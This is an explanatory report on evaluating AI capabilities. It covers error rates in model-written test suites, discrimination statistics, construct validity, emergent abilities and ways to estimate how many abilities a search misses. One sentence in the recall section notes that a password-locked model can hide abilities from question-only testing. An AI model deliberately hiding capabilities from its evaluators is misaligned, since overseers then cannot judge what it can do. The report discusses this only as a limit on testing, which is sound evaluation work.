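The checks removed 4% of the tasks at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 20% at the hardest. They also removed 19% of the trick questions and 8% of the ordinary ones. Hard questions may contain more errors, or the checking model may wrongly reject questions because they are hard. A suite therefore loses a larger share of the tasks that could reveal an advanced ability, so a tester should also read a sample of the rejected tasks.

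#### Whether a task separates strong models from weak ones

For each task with a program-checked answer, Zheng and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how well the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. They used the correlation between solving the task and doing well on the rest of the suite:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average score on the other tasks for models that solved this one, and M₀ is the same average for models that failed it. The standard deviation of all these scores is s, and p is the share of models that solved the task.

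Suppose ten models score 50%, 55% and so on up to 95% on the rest of a suite. If only the best five solve a task, M₁ is 85, M₀ is 60, s is 14.4 and p is 0.5, so the discrimination is 0.87. If only the two weakest models solve it, the discrimination is −0.70. A task that every model solves doesn't separate them.

A negative value often means that the reference answer is wrong, so strong models are marked wrong for answering correctly. But it could also mean that a weak model has an ability the others lack, which is what the search is meant to find. Automatically deleting such tasks may therefore remove real discoveries along with the errors. With only ten models on the panel, a single task's value also depends heavily on chance, so it is a reason to read the task but not enough to judge it by.

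The results for each scientist model, averaged over the nine settings, were as follows:

| Scientist model | Broken tasks | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.24 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.19 |

The correlation between the columns is −0.62, so models that wrote more broken tasks tended to write less discriminating ones. Because discrimination is measured only on tasks that passed the checks, Zheng and colleagues suggest that suites with many obvious faults also contain hidden faults, which make the tasks hard for the wrong reasons.

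That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. It rests on six models, and without GPT-5 mini it shrinks to −0.15. For computer science in English, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote suites, the published figures give a correlation of about zero. Gemini wrote the fewest broken tasks there but had the second-lowest discrimination. A low error rate is worth having for its own sake, but a tester can't assume it comes with good discrimination.

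Making questions harder doesn't guarantee that they separate models better. Liu and colleagues measured the spread of models' scores on three benchmarks before and after rewriting the questions. On all three, the rewritten questions were harder but the scores were closer together.

#### Whether better models write better tests

Zheng and colleagues also ranked the models twice, by how well they answered questions and by how well they wrote them. The question-writing ranking rewarded discrimination and penalised broken tasks and negative discrimination. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.37, which they describe as moderate. But with six models, about a quarter of random rankings would agree at least that well, so the result doesn't establish that the two skills are related.

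To choose a scientist model, a tester should have several models write a small suite in the field of interest and then inspect the tasks, rather than rely on the models' exam results. Results vary a lot by field. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's share of broken tasks in computer science was 6% in English but 24% in Chinese.

#### Whether the models keep their usual order

A new suite should usually rank models in roughly the same order as other tests of the same field. Zheng and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, ten models form 45 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 40 and disagree on 5, τ is (40 − 5)/45, or 0.78. τ ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

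Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between the rankings varied sharply between settings. In some, all the scientist models produced much the same ranking, while in others the order depended on which model had written the suite. They treat an unstable ranking as a warning that tasks may be ambiguous or fail to separate the models. In a search for hidden abilities, this check is useful for spotting problems with a whole suite but bad for deciding which tests of single abilities to keep, because a good test of a rare skill will put a model that has it first, even if that model ranks eighth overall.

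#### Whether models do better on their own family's tests

A model might find questions easier if a related model wrote them, perhaps because both learned from similar data. Across all settings, Zheng and colleagues found that such effects were usually modest. Their most detailed figures cover computer science in English, with eight families of models. They compared each family's accuracy on tasks by its own members with its accuracy on everyone else's:

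| Family | Own tasks minus others' tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 |
| Gemini | +1.8 |
| Doubao | +1.5 |
| Llama | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 |
| Grok | +0.2 |
| Qwen | −3.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 |

Gaps of one or two points could easily be chance, since each family gave only a few hundred answers to its own tasks. Claude got 79% on its own tasks and 88% on the rest, which is too large a gap to put down to chance. Zheng and colleagues point out that a family can do worse on its own tasks simply because it writes harder ones. Claude's tasks were harder for the whole panel by about three points, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

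The panel was prompted to give only the final answer, without reasoning, which may explain some of the rest. A model may be unable to reproduce its own reference answer without reasoning, or the reference answer may be wrong. This restriction also makes the panel's failures weak evidence about its abilities.

These averages don't rule out a family effect in a particular search. A false belief shared by models in the same family would barely change the average over hundreds of questions, but it could create a false discovery on the topic it concerns. Using a scientist model and a judge from outside the subject's family makes this less likely.

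#### What people found in the surviving and rejected tasks

Two people independently reviewed 150 tasks of varying apparent quality, 25 from each of the six main scientist models. Both gave complete ratings for 146 tasks, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five of those 146 (3.4%).

The raters gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the tasks, but mainly because both found nearly all of them fine. The published figures imply that they agreed on only one of the five tasks that at least one of them judged flawed. They also rated ambiguity from 1 to 5, and disagreed strongly about which tasks were ambiguous. The audit supports the claim that most of the tasks are usable, but it's too small, and its ratings too inconsistent, to show whether the software was right to remove 10.7% of them.

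### Errors in tests written by experts

Human authors make these mistakes too. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. Models submit their answers as short programs, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of these flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before correcting the scores. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the final share of problems with errors was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

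Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page that relays Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the fixes while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. A rise is to be expected, because a wrong reference answer causes correct solutions to be marked as failures. For months, the benchmark had understated what the models could do. The stable ranking also shows that Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, can reveal little about errors that affect all models alike.

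FrontierMath's 42% doesn't mean that generated tasks, with error rates of a few percent in the checks above, are cleaner than human-written ones. FrontierMath's problems are far harder, and Epoch AI examined them much more closely than anyone examined the generated tasks. A reviewer with a minute per task would have missed most of its errors. The comparison does show that expert authors and programmed scoring aren't enough on their own, especially near the limit of what people can check. (A later section describes a similar audit of a programming benchmark.)

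### How many reported abilities are real

Even an accurate test will produce mostly false discoveries if the model has few of the abilities being tested. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 possible abilities and the model has 20 of them. The test detects 80% of the abilities the model has and wrongly reports 5% of those the model lacks. It will find 16 of the 20 real abilities and report 49 of the 980 others. Only 16 of the 65 reports, about a quarter, are true.

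In general, if a share a of the abilities are real, the test detects a share d of these and wrongly reports a share f of the rest, then

share of reports that are true = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

With 200 real abilities among the 1,000, the same test would produce 160 true reports and 40 false ones, so 80% of the reports would be true. When a tester is looking for better hidden or more surprising abilities, a is usually smaller, so a single positive result is less likely to be true.

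The tester can filter out most of the false reports by retesting the 65 reported abilities on fresh tasks. If the test makes its errors independently each time, an average of 12.8 of the 16 real abilities (80%) and about 2.5 of the 49 false ones (5%) pass again. About 84% of the remaining reports are then true. The retest takes less work than the first test because it covers 65 abilities instead of 1,000, but it also loses about three real ones. The tester could reduce that loss by using more tasks per ability in the retest.

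Testing on fresh tasks removes lucky guesses and one-off mistakes in the questions, but not errors that recur for the same reason. A judge that accepts any confident, well-organised proof will also accept one on a fresh task. If the scientist model has a grammar rule wrong, all its new questions about that rule will have the wrong reference answer, and a subject model that has learned the same wrong rule will pass them all.

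Suppose that 30 of the 49 false reports come from systematic errors of this kind and the other 19 from chance:

| Stage | Real abilities | False discoveries | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Retest with independent errors | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| Retest with 30 systematic errors | 12.8 | 31 | 29% |

In the last row, the retest hardly helps, even though every report has two positive results. A hundred retests with the same judge would still leave the 30 errors, but would remove most of the real abilities from the reports.

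The tester has to fix systematic errors at their source. A program that calculates the correct answer can sometimes replace the judge, as with the bifid cipher. The tester can also test the judge with blank replies, answers to a different question, and well-written answers containing a deliberate mistake. If the judge passes these, its passing scores for the subject model are weak evidence of ability.

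Afkanpour and colleagues suggest having several different models write and check the tasks, and combining their verdicts statistically. One option is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others and gives more weight to judges that agree more often. The standard version assumes that, given the true answer, the judges make mistakes independently. If several models share a false belief, their agreement raises their estimated reliability, so they get more weight.

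For the remaining reports, the tester can therefore ask someone who knows the subject to work out the answers without seeing the models' verdicts. In the worst case above, that means checking about 44 abilities instead of 1,000.

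## Whether a set of tasks measures the ability it names

Even if a tester removes every faulty task and unreliable judge, a suite's label can be wrong. Suppose a scientist model writes 200 tasks for "spatial reasoning", all like this one: "The lamp is left of the clock. The clock is left of the vase. The vase is left of the bowl. Which object is furthest left?" Every reference answer is correct and the scoring code works. But 180 of the descriptions run from left to right, so a short program that always returns the first object mentioned would score 90%.

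Shuffling the sentences would defeat that program, but the tasks still wouldn't require spatial reasoning. A model could find the answer by looking for the one object that never comes after the words "left of", and the same method would work if the tasks said "older than" and asked for the oldest person. The suite tests a real skill, putting things in order from a description, but a tester who reads "spatial reasoning: 95%" might expect the model to rotate a shape or read a map.

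### Four kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can measure directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models and distinguishes several kinds of construct validity. Four of them show the problem with the shelf tasks.

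Content validity depends on whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. The shelf tasks cover order in a single row and leave out rotation, distance, folding and changes of viewpoint, so their content validity is poor.

Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability. Discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of different abilities. To check both, a tester could give 30 models several other tests and calculate how closely the results follow those on the shelf tasks. Here are some invented correlations:

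| Other test | Correlation with the shelf tasks |
|---|---|
| Rotating shapes on a grid | 0.35 |
| Finding a route on a map | 0.40 |
| Ordering people by age | 0.92 |
| Answering questions about a story | 0.80 |

The first two correlations should be high and the last two lower, but the reverse is true, so the shelf tasks fail both requirements.

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance elsewhere, such as how often a model gives usable directions through a building. A suite can have predictive validity without measuring the ability it names, because a test of general cleverness would also predict good directions to some extent.

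Correlations between models are of little use when only the subject model has the ability. If the other 29 models all score near zero on shape rotation, there is hardly any variation to correlate. The tester then has to check whether the subject model also passes other tests of the same ability that the rest fail.

### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

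Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare models in 16.0% of the papers. About half (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers accepted weak evidence, including authors merely suggesting that their design was closer to what users want.

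These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer read 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, which asks the authors of a benchmark to:

- define the ability and say what the benchmark leaves out;
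- keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range;
- explain the limits of any reused data;
- check for contamination and hold some tasks back;
- report the sample size and the uncertainty;
- study the errors that models make;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

They apply it to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Solving one takes reading comprehension, reasoning and arithmetic, so a low score doesn't show which of these is missing. They suggest accepting an unevaluated expression as the answer, which would take the arithmetic out of the test. They consider GSM8K broadly valid for school mathematics but are more cautious about using it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

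Most of ACD's task families would do badly on this checklist. The scientist model names an ability for each family but writes only two tasks, which can't represent much of that ability's range. Two correct answers about folded paper are only weak evidence that GPT-4o can reason about folded paper in general.

### Separating an ability from general strength

Large models beat small ones at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate, whatever they measure. This makes discriminant validity hard to check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Ryan Kearns posted online in February 2026, tries to account for model size when estimating abilities.

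Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between scores on two groups was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicts.

His method, the structured capabilities model, estimates a few underlying abilities from the pattern of scores. In simplified form, it has two steps:

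abilityⱼ = wⱼ × log(size) + uⱼ

scoreᵢ = Lᵢ₁ × ability₁ + … + Lᵢ₅ × ability₅ + eᵢ

In the first line, ability j grows with the number of parameters at a rate wⱼ, and uⱼ is how far a particular model's ability is above or below what its size would suggest. In the second line, Lᵢⱼ is how much task group i depends on ability j. The error eᵢ accounts for whatever is peculiar to that group, such as a confusing answer format, so that it doesn't distort the estimates of the abilities. A statistical comparison with random data suggested five abilities. Before fitting the equations, Kearns converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and gives more weight to a rise from 90% to 95% than to one from 60% to 65%.

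An ordinary factor model that left out model size and the converted scores produced one dominant ability, which explained 72% of the variation the task groups had in common. The structured model produced two large abilities, which explained 41% and 36%, and a third that explained 14%. The first was most closely related to counting and simple parsing, the second to common sense and sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability in the ordinary model was a stand-in for size.

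His own figures cast doubt on this. He also fitted a version with the converted scores but without size, and its three main abilities explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion alone was enough to break up the dominant ability. Including size did improve two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but that is a more modest result.

Kearns also tested predictions by leaving out each task group in turn, estimating abilities from the other 18, and predicting how the best-scoring fifth of the models would do on the missing group. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16 on the converted scale, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single group. Both methods had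 much lower error than size alone, which suggests that results on other tasks provide a good deal of information about a model beyond its size.

One of the 19 groups, "Geometric shapes", is a real counterpart to the shelf tasks. The model reads drawing commands written as code and names the shape they would draw. A model could recognise many hexagons by counting six lines, even though the task appears to test spatial reasoning. When Kearns held this group out, scores on it were related to the first two abilities, counting and common sense. No separate spatial ability appeared, but the method could hardly have found one with so few spatial tasks among the 19 groups.

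Size is also an imperfect measure of general strength, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in their training. Companies also often keep the size of their commercial models secret. A tester could instead use the average score on a range of unrelated tests, which would be a closer measure of general strength.

### Narrow coverage and unstable rankings

A tester can also check validity by reading the questions, if they can quickly find the relevant ones. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this, covering about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark suites. A user types in a skill, and the tool returns the questions that seem closest to it.

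A broad label can cover a narrow set of tasks. When the team searched for tasks about writing a function in Python, a judge model rated 87% of the returned questions relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. A high score for "programming" on these suites may therefore mostly reflect ability in Python. The gap was smaller in creative writing, with 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction.

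Diddee and colleagues then tested convergent validity by ranking eight models on a benchmark made for a particular skill and again on questions the tool had found elsewhere for the same skill. Because small sets of questions give unstable rankings anyway, they used random samples of the benchmark's own questions as a comparison. The two rankings were close for some skills but partly reversed for others. On Hinduism, some of the best models on one set were nearly the worst on the other.

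They found three causes. Sometimes the format or the scoring differed. Sometimes one word covered different skills, as when "puzzles" meant both working out the positions of coloured objects and helping a beginner with a crossword. And some questions required a fact or a standard solution, while others required the model to apply one.

The reversals may reflect problems with the search tool as much as with the benchmarks. One item in the Hinduism set was a text to complete about how to learn about the religion, which takes little knowledge of the religion itself. Diddee and colleagues kept any skill whose retrieved questions human raters judged at least partially relevant on average, and the raters often disagreed. A generated suite has the same weakness, since a scientist model can easily write questions on the right topic that need a different skill.

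### The given questions and all the others like them

A score of 70% can mean that a model solves 70% of the questions in a suite, or that it would solve about 70% of all questions of that kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as NIST AI 800-3.

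The two have different uncertainties. Take a model that always solves 70 of the 100 questions in a suite and never solves the other 30. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

and the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Running every question a thousand times would not narrow it. For this reason, two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the wider population.

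Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the strength of each model and the difficulty of each question together. These often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions. They can also show differences that equal averages hide. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about a table of penguins, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, they more often answered the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

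Generalized accuracy makes sense only if someone has defined the wider population. For the bifid cipher from the first section, the program draws a random grid and a random sentence from a known collection, so the population is every combination it could have drawn. But when a scientist model writes "27 varied problems on symmetric polynomials", the population is whatever that model would write in response to that prompt. A different scientist model would write different problems, which is one possible reason the rankings in BenchBench sometimes depended on which model wrote the suite. Filtering also changes the population. If the software rejects tasks with long answers, the score applies only to tasks with short ones.

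Near-copies cause a further problem. Suppose the 100 questions come from only ten templates, and the model either solves every question from a template or none. The suite then amounts to a sample of ten, and the standard error rises from 4.6 points to

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 14.5 percentage points

Adding a thousand questions from the same templates would not remove a flaw that the templates share. Anyone who publishes a generated suite therefore needs to state the range of topics, formats and lengths it covers, and the prompt, scientist model and filters used to make it. They should also count templates as well as questions.

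### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The choice of score can also mislead a tester about when an ability appears. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It lists dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters.

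Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability

P = pᴸ

For a ten-digit answer, steady progress on single digits looks like this:

| Accuracy per digit | Average wrong digits | Whole answers correct |
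|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The middle column falls by one digit at every step, while the last column barely changes over the first three rows and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model in the second row has a 74% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong digits, and the sudden jumps in performance became steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on whole answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-bench depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores. That figure is weaker evidence if most tasks used such scores anyway, and Bean and colleagues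 found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The rescored answers are better evidence because only the scoring changed.

Wei and colleagues had already agreed that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but they thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that marking a choice right or wrong is also all-or-nothing. For one family of models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they instead scored the probability the model gave to each option.

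Later work doesn't fully support either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions during training and found that a tipping point remained even with scores based on probabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared separate training runs and found that the results fell into two clusters, also with a continuous score. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard in which none of twelve benchmarks showed the classic jump.

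These findings can all be true. If each model acquires an ability abruptly, but at a point that depends partly on luck, average performance across thousands of models will rise smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

Partial credit is useful to someone searching for hidden abilities, whichever side is right. A model that gets eight out of ten digits right may need only a better prompt to get them all, but an all-or-nothing score would make the ability look almost absent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering a few attention heads can bring out an ability before it arises in ordinary training, though such a change may also supply part of what was missing. The last column of the table is still the relevant one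 for anyone who needs exact sums, as in a bank transfer.

### From solving tasks to having an ability

A tester who wants to say that a model "can reason about space" should write down what this predicts for tasks the model hasn't yet attempted, and what the rival explanations predict. New tasks are most informative where the predictions differ. For a model that did well on the original shelf tasks, with four possible answers to each question, they might be:

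| New tasks | Model tracks positions | Model only puts things in order | Model picks the first object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf descriptions with the sentences shuffled | about 90% | about 90% | 33% |
| Objects moved around a grid | about 80% | 25% | 25% |

The model that picks the first object gets 33% on the shuffled tasks because one of the three sentences begins with the right answer. If the subject model scores 91% on the first set and 27% on the second, the tester can say that the model puts objects in order from a description, but should drop the spatial label. If it scores 80% on both, the result supports the label, because a low score on the second set would have counted against it.

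A subject may pass such a test only because it is a strong model in general, so the tester should also predict its score from its general performance, much as Kearns used size for comparison. If other models with the same average score also get 80% on the grid tasks, the result is little evidence of a special ability in this one. Where possible, a different scientist model should write the new tasks, so that they don't repeat the first suite's habits of wording. The result should also stay similar under other prompts and scoring rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends such checks for claims of emergence, together with experiments on the model's internal mechanism.

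A claim about an ability should match the range of tasks behind it. The bifid results in the first section support the claim "decodes bifid messages in English, less reliably when the words are unrelated", which others can test. The claim "understands ciphers" would need results on many other ciphers.

This is too much work to do for all 1,330 families in an archive like ACD's. For families that nobody follows up, a tester can publish the tasks and the success rate without naming the ability.

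## How much the search misses

After checking the reported abilities, testers know roughly how many of the reports are true. They still don't know the recall, which is the share of the model's hidden abilities that the search found.

Recall is much harder to measure than the share of false discoveries. Testers can look for false discoveries by retesting each reported ability, but to calculate recall they would need a list of everything the model can do, and nobody has such a list for any large model.

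In the earlier example with 1,000 possible abilities, the model had 20 of them and the first test found 16. Recall was 80%, but we can calculate this only because we know the model had 20. A real tester would see 65 positive results and 935 negative ones, without knowing that four of the negatives were wrong. If the tester rechecked a random 100 of the negatives, even with a perfect test, there would be a 64% chance of finding none of the four. The results also wouldn't show any abilities outside the list of 1,000.

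Abilities also have no natural unit. A search that finds only the bifid cipher has 100% recall on a list with the single entry "old ciphers", but 5% on a list that names twenty of them. A recall figure therefore means little without the list used to calculate it.

### Where an ability can get lost

For a search to find an ability, the scientist model has to propose a suitable task, the subject model has to succeed at it, and the finding has to survive later checks:

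recall = P(proposed) × P(shown, if proposed) × P(confirmed, if shown)

The earlier example used 80% for both the first test and the retest. If the scientist model proposes suitable tasks for only half of the subject's abilities, recall is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%.

Testers can estimate the last two factors with abilities they already know the model has. The first is harder, because it depends on ideas that the scientist model rarely or never has. If the chance of proposing a suitable task is q in each round, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such proposal in 5,000 rounds is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁰:

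| Chance per round | Chance in 5,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

Doubling the length of the search raises the last figure only to about 10%.

Even a tester who knows every possible task in advance can miss something. Wu and colleagues prove this for rule-like abilities such as addition, where having the ability means getting every case right. A model could fail only on a few inputs that the tester happens not to try. If it is wrong on M of 2ⁿ possible inputs, the number of questions needed to reliably distinguish it from a perfect model grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ/M. With 40-bit inputs and 1,000 errors, that is on the order of a billion questions.

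The proof concerns hidden errors, but a hidden ability can be just as narrow. If a search uses only questions, and none of them includes the password, it could miss everything hidden in a password-locked model.

### Comparing the suite with an outside list

Someone who lacks a list of the model's abilities can use one made for another purpose. Afkanpour and colleagues reported that the 433 mathematical abilities generated by ACE covered 94% of those defined in Wikipedia. A copy of the instructions for their software, *automated capability evaluation*, describes a program that collects Wikipedia pages and a language model that matches them with the generated abilities. The matching can also run in the other direction, to find generated abilities that have no counterpart in Wikipedia.

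The 94% is good evidence that the scientist model didn't leave out whole branches of mathematics. It is weaker evidence about narrower skills, because the figure depends on what counts as a match. If the language model accepts ordinary integration as a match for Lebesgue integration, the figure overstates how well the list is covered, because a model can score very differently on the two.

The two lists probably aren't independent either. The scientist model has very likely learned from Wikipedia, so it should be good at reproducing Wikipedia's topics. Mathematics is also unusually well catalogued. A tester would struggle to find an equally complete outside list for skills such as negotiation or repairing old machinery. An encyclopedia is also unlikely to have an article on an ability that nobody expected a model to have.

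ACE may also leave a covered ability untested, because it predicts many scores instead of measuring them, and the predictions can miss isolated strengths. If a tester measured an evenly spread half of the generated abilities, the suite would cover 94% of Wikipedia's list, but the subject model would attempt tasks for only about 47% of it.

### Whether new tasks keep appearing

Another possible sign that a search is incomplete is that it keeps finding new things. Lu and colleagues found that after 5,000 generations of ACD, about 20% of proposals still passed the novelty check, not far below the average of 27% for the whole run. At the average cost of a generation, each new task family cost about 45 cents by the end, compared with 34 cents over the whole run.

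Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that ACD had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's abilities. The search had not run out of new tasks, but a new task may test a familiar skill or something GPT-4o can't do. The rate also depends on how strict the novelty check is. A stricter check could have given a rate of 2% for the same proposals, which would have made the search look almost complete.

#### Repeating the search

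Lu and colleagues also repeated the search with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and got similar collections of tasks. They suggest that ACD can produce a stable "capability signature" for a model. This consistency helps when comparing two models, because a difference between their results is less likely to come from luck in the search.

Similar results across repeated runs are weak evidence of high recall, meaning that the search finds most of the model's abilities. The runs used the same scientist model, so they probably tended to miss the same abilities. If GPT-4o never proposes the bifid cipher, ten runs will all miss it and still produce similar collections.

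#### Changing the scientist model

Using a different scientist model is a better check. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, 5,000 generations produced 2,873 new families in 46 clusters, compared with 1,330 in 25 clusters when GPT-4o was the scientist. On a map of the task descriptions, Sonnet's tasks broadly covered the regions GPT-4o had reached and extended into others. They included biological systems inspired by quantum physics, languages designed across cultures, and reasoning based on synesthesia, a condition in which people may, for example, see sounds as colours.

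Both searches tested GPT-4o, so the extra regions reflect the scientist model and not anything new in GPT-4o. The first search therefore missed kinds of task that GPT-4o could at least have attempted, even though that search's results were stable.

In ACD, the scientist model discards proposals that resemble existing tasks, so changing the model may change the filter as well as the ideas. If Sonnet's filter was looser, the counts exaggerate the difference. With Sonnet, 57% of proposals were accepted. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that Sonnet's more imaginative tasks are extremely hard to score definitively. A plausible page about quantum-inspired biology may show only that a model can write plausibly about any subject.

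Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models together. This would also allow a rough estimate of recall, using a method ecologists call capture–recapture. If one scientist model leads to 60 confirmed abilities and another to 80, with 40 in common, then the first search found half of what the second found. Its recall is therefore about 50%, and the subject has about 60 / 0.5 = 120 abilities. Together the searches found 100 of them.

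This calculation assumes that finding an ability in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Scientist models trained on much the same human writing tend to test for the same abilities, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated recall too high. If the subject had 200 further abilities that neither scientist would test for, the estimate would still be 120.

### What the Good–Turing estimate measures

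The novelty rate resembles a quantity from statistics. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next draw from some source will be of a kind not seen before. If N is the number of independent draws so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next draw is new ≈ N₁ / N

If 200 kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 draws, the estimated chance that the next draw is a new kind is 20%. This is because a draw picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of being a kind that is missing from the other 999. The next draw from the same source should behave in much the same way, so about 20% of the next few draws will be new kinds. The rate then falls as more kinds are found.

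The estimate doesn't give the number of kinds still unseen. The missing 20% could consist of a few hundred rare kinds or several million very rare ones.

When the draws are proposals from a scientist model, the Good–Turing estimate describes what that model tends to propose. An ability that the scientist model would never test has zero probability and doesn't affect the estimate, however good the subject is at it. If the scientist model knew only ten kinds of task, the estimate would soon be near zero, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the search was complete.

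ACD also breaks the assumption of independent draws, because each prompt depends on what is already in the archive. In an extreme case, a scientist model can generate exactly 1,000 kinds of task and never repeats one until it has used them all. After 1,000 draws, every kind has appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next draw will be new is 100%, even though no new kinds remain. Counts from the archive are also unsuitable for the estimate, because ACD discards most repeats before they reach it.

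A tester could get a valid estimate by sending the scientist model the same prompt 1,000 times, without showing it earlier results. They would then sort all the proposals, including repeats, into kinds and count the kinds that appeared only once. The estimate would apply only to that scientist model and prompt, but it would show whether more draws were worthwhile.

#### Drawing from the subject model instead

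*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies this kind of estimate to the subject model's answers. Its method, KnowSum, estimates how many mathematical theorems, human diseases or other items of a given kind a model knows, based on how often different items appear in its output. Asking the model how many theorems it knows doesn't work, because the answers are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

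To estimate a total, the method has to look further ahead than the next draw. The basic formula for the number of new kinds in a further t × N draws is

new kinds ≈ tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − t⁴N₄ + …

where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, and so on. Say that 1,000 answers contain 200 theorems seen once, 90 seen twice, 50 three times, 30 four times and 20 five times, with the remaining answers spread over a few very common ones. For another 500 answers, t is 0.5 and the formula gives

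100 − 22.5 + 6.3 − 1.9 + 0.6 = 82.5

or about 82 new theorems. For another 10,000 answers, t is 10 and the terms are 2,000, 9,000, 50,000 and 300,000, so small accidents in the counts swamp the result. KnowSum uses a smoothed version, which gives less weight to the later terms.

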